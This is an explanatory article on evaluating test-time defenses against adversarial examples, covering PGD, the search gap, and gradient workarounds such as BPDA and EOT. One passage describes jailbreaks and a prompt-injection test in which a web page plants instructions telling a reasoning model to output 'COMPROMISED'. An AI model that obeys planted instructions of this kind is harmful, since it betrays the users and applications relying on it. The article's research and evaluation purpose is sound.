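# Attacking a test-time defense and its base model as one classifier

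## Adversarial inputs and defenses that run at test time

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Some defenses change only how a model is trained. Others, called test-time defenses, act each time an input arrives, by cleaning the image, adjusting the model's parameters, or having the model reason at length before it answers. A test-time defense and its base model together turn an input into an output, so an attacker can treat them as one function and search for inputs on which that function fails.

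Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites work from 2004 on evading the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could use gradients to produce adversarial examples for neural networks. Images became the usual test case, partly because pixel values vary almost continuously, so gradient methods apply to them directly.

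### The attacker's problem

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation δ is a set of small changes, one for each pixel value, that moves the prediction away from the correct label y when added to x. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the model label the original image correctly.

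Without some limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. The most common limit is a bound, written ε, on the largest change to any single pixel value (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). The set of all images within that bound is called the ε-ball around x. Digital images store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models usually rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest possible step is 1/255. A bound of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value up or down by as many as 8 steps, about 3% of the range, which people barely notice. This bound remains a common setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny color photographs in ten categories. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, uses it by default.

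*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes can fool a classifier, using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at 8/255 the total shift is about 96 times the average weight, though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. The direction of the changes matters, because random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, a network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images, and networks trained on random noise did about as badly (86.2% and 90.4%).

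To find a good direction, the attacker solves an optimization problem:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and every pixel value staying between 0 and 1.

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the right label. The attacker doesn't care about the loss for its own sake. What matters is a wrong label, and the loss is a stand-in that has a slope to climb. The standard way to climb it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. It repeats three steps:

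1. Run the model on the current x + δ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which tells the attacker whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
2. Move every pixel value by a fixed small amount α in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Project back into the ball: cut any change that has grown beyond ε back to ε, and keep the values within the valid range.

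Projected gradient descent increases the classifier's loss, which is the same as descending on the negative loss. A single step of size ε gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier at ε = 4/255, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three iterations to get a wrong label. Some images on defended models take thousands of iterations.

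PGD uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or none and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Black-box attackers can estimate gradients from the model's scores, search at random, or craft a perturbation on a substitute model that may also fool the target. Evaluators usually assume white-box access because they want to measure worst-case robustness. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it faces, and NIST classifies such attacks as white-box.

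The best-established defense, adversarial training, turns the attacker's problem into part of the training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of training images and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. The quality of the inner attack matters a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained against their one-step attack and cut the error on one-step adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that, with large ε, networks trained this way overfit to the one-step perturbations and had no robustness to PGD at all.

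In April 2026, the top network on the public leaderboard RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was adversarially trained and had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard had 94.78% and 0.0%. The small difference in clean accuracy somewhat understates how much adversarial training reduces it, because the top network is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were substantially less accurate on clean images.

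### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it labels correctly at every point of the ε-ball around the image. Nobody can check every point, because at 8/255 each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possible settings, and an attack tries perhaps a few thousand of the resulting combinations. Finding a misclassified input proves that the image is not robust, but if the attack finds none, the evaluator scores the image as robust even though the attack may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value but never lower, leaving aside classifiers whose output is random. The difference is the search gap.

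A fixed network's measured accuracy falls when the attack improves. Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy on their CIFAR-10 model under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They had some reason to think that PGD was close to the best gradient-based attack, because runs from 100,000 random starting points around an image ended at very similar loss values. They conceded that this did not rule out isolated points with much higher loss.

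Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks that counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds. They ran it on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. One model had 89.48% accuracy under a PGD variant that maximized the usual loss, but 0.00% under a variant that maximized a different loss.

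The choice of loss matters because PGD follows the loss's gradient, which can vanish even when the classifier is no more robust. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 doesn't change which score is highest, so every image keeps its label and the same adversarial inputs still fool the model. But the model now assigns a probability of almost exactly 1 to its chosen label, and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with roughly this problem. Their PGD variant with the usual loss put its robust accuracy at 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack put it at 40.22%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD's estimate far more accurate.

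The robust margin of a classifier at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently. Multiplying the classifier's scores by 1,000 greatly changes its measured accuracy under attack but leaves the margin unchanged.

The robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on the true figure, and it can be tight. RobustBench lists a small network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24% and a measured accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies between the two. But that network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and the high-scoring entries have no such proof. Those entries have only an upper bound, which a stronger attack can lower. Another entry's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% under a stronger attack.

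### Defenses that compute at test time

The defenses discussed so far are static, meaning their computation is fixed once training ends. An adversarially trained network, for example, applies the same parameters in the same way to every input. A test-time defense, in the broad sense, is any computation added at inference to resist adversarial inputs. The base model is the trained model without that addition. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) sorts vision defenses that optimize or adapt at inference into two families.

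Purification changes the input x before it reaches the base model f. If T is the cleaning step, the defended system computes f(T(x)). For example, the defender can add random noise to the incoming image, remove it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones), and pass the result to the classifier. The defender hopes that the noise will drown out the attacker's perturbation and that the diffusion model will restore the image without it.

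Model adaptation leaves the input alone and changes the model. In *dent*, a method that Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, proposed, the model makes a prediction on a batch of test images and then adjusts a small set of its own parameters, the ones that rescale and shift its internal signals, to make those predictions more confident. After the batch the parameters go back to their old values. (The full method also blurs the input by an adjustable amount, so it has a foot in purification too.)

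Wang and colleagues argue that a defense like this moves last, because the attacker commits to a perturbation before the model adapts. Their tests showed large gains. But they also describe the update as deterministic given the input, the model and earlier updates. An attacker with white-box access can therefore run the same update before submitting anything, at least if the attacker also knows what else is in the batch. Croce and colleagues assume roughly this much access in their threat model. Their attacker knows the test-time procedure and the parameters of every network involved, and lacks only the random numbers that the defense will draw.

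A defense can be hard to attack even when the attacker knows its procedure. Many of these defenses run long loops that can make gradients vanish or blow up, and some add randomness, so the same image gives different answers on different runs. Attackers have workarounds for steps without usable gradients (BPDA) and for randomness (EOT), but these take extra computation and do not always work well. Such obstacles hinder the search for inputs that fool the defense, whether or not those inputs still exist.

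### Reasoning models

Language models have introduced another kind of test-time computation. A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token requires a pass through the whole network, with the prompt and everything written so far as input. A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before its answer. Generating this text uses inference compute, since every token requires another pass, and the answer depends on the text. Reasoning for longer therefore adds computation between the prompt and the answer without changing the model's parameters.

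In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks better when they reason for longer. Attacks succeeded less often in many settings, though not all, without any adversarial training on the tasks.

Attacks on language models differ from perturbations within an ε-ball. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce output its restrictions should block. A prompt injection plants instructions in untrusted material, such as a web page, that an application adds to the model's prompt alongside its own trusted instructions. In one test by Zaremba and colleagues, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page that contained both the right answer and planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED" instead. Text has no natural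 equivalent of a bound like 8/255, so they described the attacker's strength by other measures, such as the length of the prompt or the number of tries. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Just as accuracy under one attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the success rate of one attack is a lower bound on that of the strongest attack, so a better attack could succeed more often even when the measured rate is low.

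For both purified images and long chains of reasoning, a good score can mean that the defense works or that the attack was too weak. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard of the same name, restricts entries to keep out defenses that make standard attacks fail "without truly improving robustness". One restriction excludes models that run an optimization loop at inference. The paper argues that reliable evaluation matters more than being open to every defense, and it promises to lift the rule if reliable tests for such models appear. The exclusion keeps the rankings cleaner, but it doesn't show whether any particular excluded defense works. Suppose a base model withstands an attack on half of its test images, and withstands the same attack on two thirds of them with a test-time defense in front of it. For the additional images, the defense may have moved the nearest failing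 input farther away, or the attack may have failed to find it.

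## What composition does to the robust margin

When a defense changes the input, the composed classifier is F(x) = f(T(x)), where T cleans the image and the base model f labels the result. Take an image x that F labels correctly, and let B be the set of points to which f gives any other label. An input x′ makes F fail exactly when T(x′) lands in B. The failing inputs of F are therefore the preimage of B under T, meaning every input that T sends into B, and the robust margin is the distance to the nearest of them:

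margin_F(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ for which T(x′) is in B.

T changes which inputs lead to f's failing points and how far away those inputs are, but it doesn't remove any of the points. Some points of B may become unreachable because no input produces them, and others may become easier to reach. The definition also covers defenses that adapt the model instead of the input. For these, F(x) = f(x; θ(x)), where θ(x) is the model's parameters after it has adapted to x, and the failing inputs are those that f mislabels with those parameters.

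### A bound on the margin

Suppose that T never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor L, so that ‖T(a) − T(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all a and b. Such a map is called L-Lipschitz. Let x′ be any failing input of F. Since f labels T(x) and T(x′) differently, those two points are at least margin_f(T(x)) apart. T can have stretched the distance between x and x′ by a factor of at most L, so the inputs themselves are at least margin_f(T(x))/L apart. This holds for every failing input, which gives

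margin_F(x) ≥ margin_f(T(x)) / L.

A defense T can raise the lower bound margin_f(T(x))/L by moving x deeper into its class, which increases the numerator. It can also lower L by contracting, so that T shrinks any change the attacker makes to the input. These two effects can conflict, because pushing both classes away from the boundary pulls them apart, which stretches the space somewhere. The location of the stretching matters because, if the Lipschitz condition holds only within a distance r of x, the margin is still at least the smaller of r and margin_f(T(x))/L. A purifier's output can therefore jump abruptly between classes without harm, as long as the jumps occur far from realistic images.

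For example, let f(u, v) be the sign of u + 3v, and let x = (1, 0). In straight-line distance, x is 1/√10 ≈ 0.316 from the boundary, and the nearest boundary point is (0.9, −0.3). The argument also works for the distance behind the ε-ball, which is the largest change to any single value, though the numbers differ. The table shows the effect of several choices of T, where "depth" means margin_f(T(x)).

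| T(u, v) | Depth | L | Bound | True margin of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u, v), no defense | 0.316 | 1 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| (u + 1, v), shift | 0.632 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| (u, 0), projection | 0.316 | 1 | 0.316 | 1 |
| (u, 2v), stretch | 0.316 | 2 | 0.158 | 0.164 |
| (10u, 10v), scaling | 3.16 | 10 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| (100u, 100v), scaling | 31.6 | 100 | 0.316 | 0.316 |

The shift doubles the margin at x by moving x deeper into the positive class, but it shrinks the margin for the negative class. The point (−1, 0), which f labels negative with a margin of 0.316, moves onto the boundary.

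The projection gives a larger gain than the bound guarantees. L describes the direction that T contracts least, and the projection leaves u unchanged, so L is 1. But the projection also sets v, the value to which f is most sensitive, to 0, so F becomes the sign of u. An attacker who targets f alone might submit (0.89, −0.31), which f labels negative. The projection turns this into (0.89, 0), and F labels it positive. The gain is real, since no failing input of F lies within distance 1 of x. The projection may still reduce accuracy, because F can no longer use any information v carried about the correct label. A map that sent every image to the same point would have L = 0 and an infinite margin, but the classifier would be useless because it would give every image the same label.

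The stretch roughly halves the margin. A real example of such a stretch is a learned cleaning network that amplifies an attacker's changes. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) found that attackers can target the cleaning model itself and make its output contain more unwanted noise than the adversarial input image.

Diffusion purification, by contrast, seems to contract. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, held a purifier's random noise fixed and fed it many slightly different versions of the same image. The versions lay about 1.00 from their center before purification and about 0.24 after it. If every direction shrank that much, the margin would be about four times the depth. But an average over sampled neighbors isn't a Lipschitz constant, and the attacker can choose the direction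 that shrinks least. In the same experiments, purification with one standard sampler moved attacked CIFAR-10 images farther from the clean originals, from a distance of 1.08 to 3.64, which undercuts the common explanation that purification brings an attacked image back to the clean one. This is compatible with the bound, which doesn't require T(x) to be near x, only that T keeps neighboring inputs together and well inside the right class.

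### Same margin, smaller gradient

Scaling both values by 10 moves every point ten times farther from the boundary but keeps it on the same side, so F gives every input the same label as f. The scaling also stretches every distance tenfold, so the margin doesn't change.

When T scales the input by k, the nearest failing input is still 0.316 away, but the loss gradient changes. Suppose f gives the positive label a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^−(u+3v)), and the loss is −log p. At x, the gradient has length 0.85 without the defense and k√10/(1 + eᵏ) with it, which is about 0.0014 for k = 10 and about 10⁻⁴¹ for k = 100. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic its small size would not affect the attack. But at k = 100 the probability rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and an attack that computes the gradient from 1 − p gets zero, just as it did when the scores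 were multiplied by 1,000.

### Splitting a measured gain

Measured robust accuracy equals true robust accuracy plus the search gap. Writing this out for F and for f and subtracting gives

measured(F) − measured(f) = [true(F) − true(f)] + [gap(F) − gap(f)].

The first bracket is the change in how many images are really robust, and the second is the change in how many failing inputs the attacks miss. Scaling by 100 affects only the second. Nobody can compute either bracket exactly for a real network, but an evaluator can attack F harder, and any resulting drop in the measured value was search gap.

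Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied ordinary preprocessing steps like resizing, which nobody intended as a defense. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with methods that use only the predicted label. Without preprocessing, one attack found adversarial images at an average distance of 3.6 from the originals. When the system first shrank each image from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 224 × 224 by keeping one pixel from each block, the average distance for the same attack rose to 16.5. Taken at face value, this would mean that resizing made the classifier more than four times as robust.

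The improved attack works on the small image, then computes the nearest large image that shrinks to the result, using the preimage calculation from the start of this section. It reached a distance of 3.7. The original attack had spread its changes over all the pixels, including those the resizing discards. The large image is about 4.6 times as wide and as tall as the small one, so a perturbation of the same strength per pixel is 4.6 times as long, and 3.6 × 4.6 is about 16.5. Nearly the whole increase was search gap. Extra queries would probably not have closed it. In a test with another attack, the distance leveled off after around 10,000 queries and never got as low as the informed version's.

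Other preprocessors gave more mixed results. When the system resized images by averaging neighboring pixels (bilinear interpolation), the distance fell from 25.5 to 6.0 once the attack took the resizing into account. That is still above the bare classifier's 3.6, and some of the remaining increase is probably real, since averaging shrinks differences between inputs. With JPEG compression at quality 60, the distance fell from 9.2 to 1.5, which is below 3.6, so compression may have made the system easier to fool. Compression rounds values, so a tiny change in the input can push a value to the next rounding step, and no finite Lipschitz constant L bounds that effect. But each of these distances is only the smallest that a label-only attack could find, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

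Keeping the preprocessor secret doesn't help much either. Sitawarin and colleagues could identify a typical resizing step from the system's outputs with about 50 queries.

### The Anti-Adversary defense

A published defense comes close to the scaling example. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed running an attack in reverse. The defense takes the label ŷ that f already gives to the input, and changes the input so that f becomes more confident in ŷ:

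g(x) = f(x + γ), where γ is chosen to minimize L(f(x + γ), ŷ).

In practice the defense takes two steps, each of which moves every pixel value by 0.15 in the direction that lowers this loss. Together they can move a value by 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 the attacker is allowed. The defense appeared to raise the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 60.53% to 79.21% under AutoAttack, without retraining or any change in its clean accuracy of 88.25%.

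In the two-dimensional example, the same two steps move x = (1, 0) to (1.3, 0.3), and u + 3v rises from 1 to 2.2. If an attacker submits (0.89, −0.31), just across the boundary, f labels it negative, so the defense moves it further to the negative side, to (0.59, −0.61). The attack still works, and the defense has increased the confidence in the wrong answer. Two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary end up at least 0.76 apart however close together they started, but this stretching happens at f's own boundary, where it does no good, and the margin at x is still 0.316.

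The same reasoning applies to a deep network. The defense raises the probability of whichever label f assigns, and once that probability is above one half, no other label can exceed it. So g gives each input the same label as f, and both fail on the same inputs. Croce and colleagues did see numerical inaccuracy move the boundary, but this was rare and went away with a smaller step size. Apart from such cases, true robust accuracy does not change, and the whole gain of 18.7 points is search gap.

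Croce and colleagues confirmed this with two attacks. RayS, which uses only the predicted label and so is unaffected by confidence, reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defense. They also computed adversarial inputs on the base model and tested them on both models, and accuracy was 63.7% on each. Attacking only the base model is a good test here because both models fail on the same inputs, though it is usually a poor test of a defense. For the same reason, the 60.53% robust accuracy that AutoAttack measured on the base model is also an upper bound on the defended model's robust accuracy.

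Alfarra and colleagues recognized that an attacker who knows the design can find inputs that fool f, and that these also fool g. They concluded that f's worst-case robust accuracy is a lower bound on g's. But their reasoning gives an upper bound, because if every input that fools f also fools g, then g can be at most as robust as f.

The main argument for the defense was practical. Many commercial systems reveal only their outputs, so black-box attacks are the realistic threat, and the defense helped a great deal against those. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 4.8% accuracy under NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores, and 72.7% with the defense. The defense's paper also proves, under some assumptions, that a simple black-box attack called SimBA needs more queries against the defended network g than against the base network f, and sometimes never succeeds.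 These results show how hard it is for particular attacks to find adversarial examples. If the defense leaves the predicted labels unchanged, the network's true robust accuracy is still at most 4.8%, so the 72.7% figure overstates it by at least 67.9 points. The defense would be a real obstacle to an attacker limited to score-based methods, but RayS gets around it with 10,000 queries, using only the predicted labels.

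### Random defenses and batches

A defense whose answers vary from run to run needs a rule for the final answer before it has a margin at all. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, take the average score over the defense's random draws:

F(x) = E[f(T(x))], estimated by (1/H) · [f(T₁(x)) + … + f(T_H(x))],

where T₁ to T_H are H separate draws. F is a deterministic function even though T is random, so it has a set of failing inputs and a margin like any other classifier. A majority vote over the draws also works, but it can give a different answer. If the correct label leads by 1 point in two draws and trails by 5 in a third, it wins the vote and loses the average. The attack has to target whichever rule the system uses.

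The number of draws also affects scoring. Hill and colleagues found many images whose label varied when they averaged about 10 draws but was consistently correct with about 150. An evaluator who counts such an image as broken after one wrong answer is counting a chance error as a successful attack, so the measured robust accuracy of a random defense can fall below F's true robust accuracy.

Suppose the defender of the two-dimensional classifier adds independent random noise to u and v, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.316. A single draw then mislabels the clean input (1, 0) about 16% of the time. With many draws, the vote and the average both converge to the sign of u + 3v. F is then the same classifier as f, with a margin of 0.316, and the noise only makes single answers unreliable. Averaging can move a curved boundary, and randomized smoothing averages over noise to certify a minimum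 margin.

Hill and colleagues defended an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network by first cleaning each image in 1,500 noisy steps, guided by a model of natural images. The network alone had 0% accuracy under PGD. The defended system had 78.9% accuracy on adversarial images made against the network alone, but 54.9% under an attack designed for the full system, which averages predictions over random runs. At least 24 points of the higher figure were therefore search gap, accuracy that remained only because the first attack missed adversarial images that exist. The 54.9% is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower it.

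Other defenses process a batch of images together, so the label of x depends on its neighbors. Croce and colleagues consider attackers who control one image in the batch and attackers who control all of them, and the margin depends on how many images the attacker controls. Suppose T subtracts the batch average, and the batch holds x = (1, 0) and a second image at (0, 0). An attacker who can change only x has to move it by 0.316, as before. One who can change both images has to move each by only 0.158. An attacker who controls only the second image can flip the label of x by moving that image by 0.316.

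### What invariance takes away

A model that has never seen rotated, blurred or noisy images makes mistakes on them, so a defender who uses random transformations usually fine-tunes the model on transformed images until its answers stop changing. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that this undoes the defense. If the base model f gives T(x) the same label as x, for every input x and every random draw of the transformation T, then the composed classifier F satisfies F(x) = f(x) everywhere. F therefore fails on the same inputs as f, and the defense has no effect on the margin.

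They prove a gradual version of this in a one-dimensional setting. Inputs of the two classes follow bell curves centered on −1 and +1, f is the sign of x, and the attacker can move an input by 1. The defense adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which both randomizes the input and shifts it. The appendix of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* works through the cases:

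| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Defense added, f unchanged | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Boundary refitted to the noisy inputs | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Refitted, with majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% |

The protection appears when the defense damages accuracy and disappears as the defender repairs the damage. Even the protection in the middle rows is doubtful. The last column counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of *all* inputs that are still correct under attack, and it is 50% in every row. The 70.4% is higher than the 59.4% only because the noisy classifier had already failed on more of the inputs. (The exact tie is special to an attacker who can move inputs by 1.)

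Real networks followed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defense that applies several randomly chosen image transformations in random order, with up to six transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised the model's clean accuracy above 90% and the same attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With added noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label almost never worked before fine-tuning but worked much more often afterward. BaRT's original evaluation had put its robust accuracy at 24 times that of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that the gradient approximation used in that evaluation was ineffective and had made BaRT look far too robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-evaluated a series of published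 defenses, took the broader view that randomness rarely helps a defense that has no principled use for it.

The invariance argument assumes that f ignores the transformation on *every* input, but good clean accuracy only requires this on realistic images. A defense could in principle preserve the labels of clean images and change those of adversarial ones, as purification aims to do. Gao and colleagues name this as one way future defenses could avoid the problem. They also acknowledge that random preprocessing makes attacks harder when the attacker has few queries and doesn't know the transformations.

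Training can also cover the whole composed classifier. In *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) averaged a network's outputs over eight fixed crops of each CIFAR-10 image. With ordinary training on the crops, accuracy under PGD rose from 4.1% to 13.0%, but a closely related attack reduced it to 0.0%, so the apparent gain was search gap. They then trained the network adversarially, aiming every training attack at the combined loss over all the crops. This gave 54.4% accuracy under seven-step PGD, compared with 49.7% for standard adversarial training, and slightly higher clean accuracy. On handwritten digits, most of the benefit disappeared when the training attacks targeted one crop at a time.

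## How an attacker gets gradients through a defense

To run PGD on the composed classifier F(x) = f(T(x)), the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original input x. The chain rule splits it into two factors:

∇ₓL(f(T(x)), y) = J_T(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), taken at z = T(x).

The right-hand factor, the base model's ordinary gradient at the cleaned image, is usually easy to compute. J_T(x) holds the derivatives of the defense T, which measure how much each output value changes when each input value changes. These derivatives can be hard to compute or use because T may have no useful derivative, may change at random from run to run, or may be a long loop whose derivatives vanish or explode.

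Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called these obstacles obfuscated gradients and described an attack for each. They tested the defenses from nine papers at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

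| Defense | What it does | Obstacle | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros | No useful derivative | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses images, or rebuilds them from patches of clean ones | No useful derivative, some randomness | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs at unusual distances from their neighbors | No useful derivative | 5% |
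| Stochastic activation pruning | Drops some of the network's internal signals at random | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Rescales the image by a random amount | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a nearby one that a generative model rates as more probable | Long loop | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Searches for the closest image that a generative network can produce | Long loop | 55% |
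| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made against another network | None found | 15% |

The rows are not a ranking, since the datasets and the allowed perturbations differ.

### Steps with no useful derivative

The earlier two-dimensional classifier labels (u, v) by the sign of u + 3v. Suppose T rounds both values to the nearest half. T's output then stays constant as the input changes slightly, and jumps only when a value crosses a rounding threshold. T's derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, which makes the product in the chain rule zero too, so PGD has no direction to follow.

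Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this with a different rule for each direction of the computation:

1. Forward, run the real defense and the real base model, and compute the loss.
2. Backward, take the base model's gradient at T(x), and multiply it by the derivative of a smooth stand-in g that behaves roughly like T.

Many purifiers return an image close to the one they received, so the simplest stand-in is the identity, g(x) = x, whose derivative is 1. The attacker then uses the base model's gradient at T(x) as if it were the gradient at x.

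At x = (1, 0), rounding changes nothing, and f gives the positive label a probability of 0.73. The gradient of the loss there is (−0.27, −0.81), and the identity passes it back to x unchanged. A PGD step of 0.2 moves x to (0.8, −0.2), which T rounds back to (1, 0), so the output doesn't change. The next step has the same direction and reaches (0.6, −0.4), which T rounds to (0.5, −0.5). Now u + 3v is −1, and the attack has worked. The rounding removed the gradient but didn't change the margin at x, which is 0.25 with or without rounding if distance means the largest change to either value.

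The attack should run the real defense in the forward pass and use the stand-in only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both, the attack became useless against PixelDefend and many times weaker against thermometer encoding. The stand-in should also fit the defense. A ten-level thermometer code turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, which looks nothing like the original, so they replaced each digit's jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 0%. A version of the defense that also used adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. The network had been trained against a weaker attack and had learned to resist only that one.

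A poor approximation of a defense's gradients can make the defense look much more robust than it is. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* showed this with BaRT, which chains random image transformations. The paper tested a version limited to transformations with exact derivatives, so that approximate gradients could be compared with exact ones. The same PGD attack left 26% accuracy with exact gradients, 41% with the identity as the approximation, and 65% with small neural networks trained to imitate most of the transformations. The networks were the most elaborate approximation but worked worst. Each output pixel of such a network can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while a crop can move a pixel much farther across a 224-pixel image. The networks had also been trained on untouched images but received partly transformed ones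 during the attack, and one bad approximation in a chain can spoil the whole gradient. An evaluator who relied on the 65% figure would have overestimated accuracy under attack by at least 39 points, despite attacking the whole system.

A gradient can also exist but be useless to an attacker. A defense called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which signals survive, so the loss is broken into many small regions, and the gradient in one region has little to do with the gradient in the next. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes an attack that averages the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which recovers the overall slope of the loss around it. The attack reduced the defense's accuracy from a reported 13.1% to 0% for an ordinary network, and from a reported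 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

### Random steps

When T is random, the gradient from one run describes only that run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n independent draws T₁ to Tₙ:

(1/n) · [∇ₓL(f(T₁(x)), y) + … + ∇ₓL(f(Tₙ(x)), y)].

Averaging the gradients from n random draws of the defense estimates the gradient of the average loss, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Each PGD step then needs n passes through the defense. Suppose that for one pixel value the true average gradient is 0.1, and single draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the average falls as 1/√n, so the attacker gets the sign right about 54% of the time with 1 draw, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. An attack with 100 steps of 400 draws needs 40,000 passes for each image. Hill and colleagues put the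 usual number of draws at about 10 to 30, which in this example would give the right sign only 62% to 71% of the time.

Defenders have sometimes treated the computation this requires as protection. The paper that introduced random resizing called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack. EOT reduced that accuracy to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues object to counting computation as protection, because a classifier is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

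The extra computation is also often avoidable. Gao and colleagues attacked five random defenses that earlier work had broken with EOT, this time using plain PGD with one draw per step and adjusting the number and size of the steps. Success rates were between 96.1% and 100%. Breaking random resizing took 200 gradient computations, while the earlier attack had used 30,000. They argue that PGD already averages over its own steps. In the example above, 400 steps with one draw each would leave the pixel value on the correct side of its starting point about 94% of the time, if the gradient stayed the same and the ε bound didn't interfere. One step with 400 draws would do so 98% of the time, but the one-draw attack updates the input after every draw. In their experiments, EOT helped only when the defense was very random.

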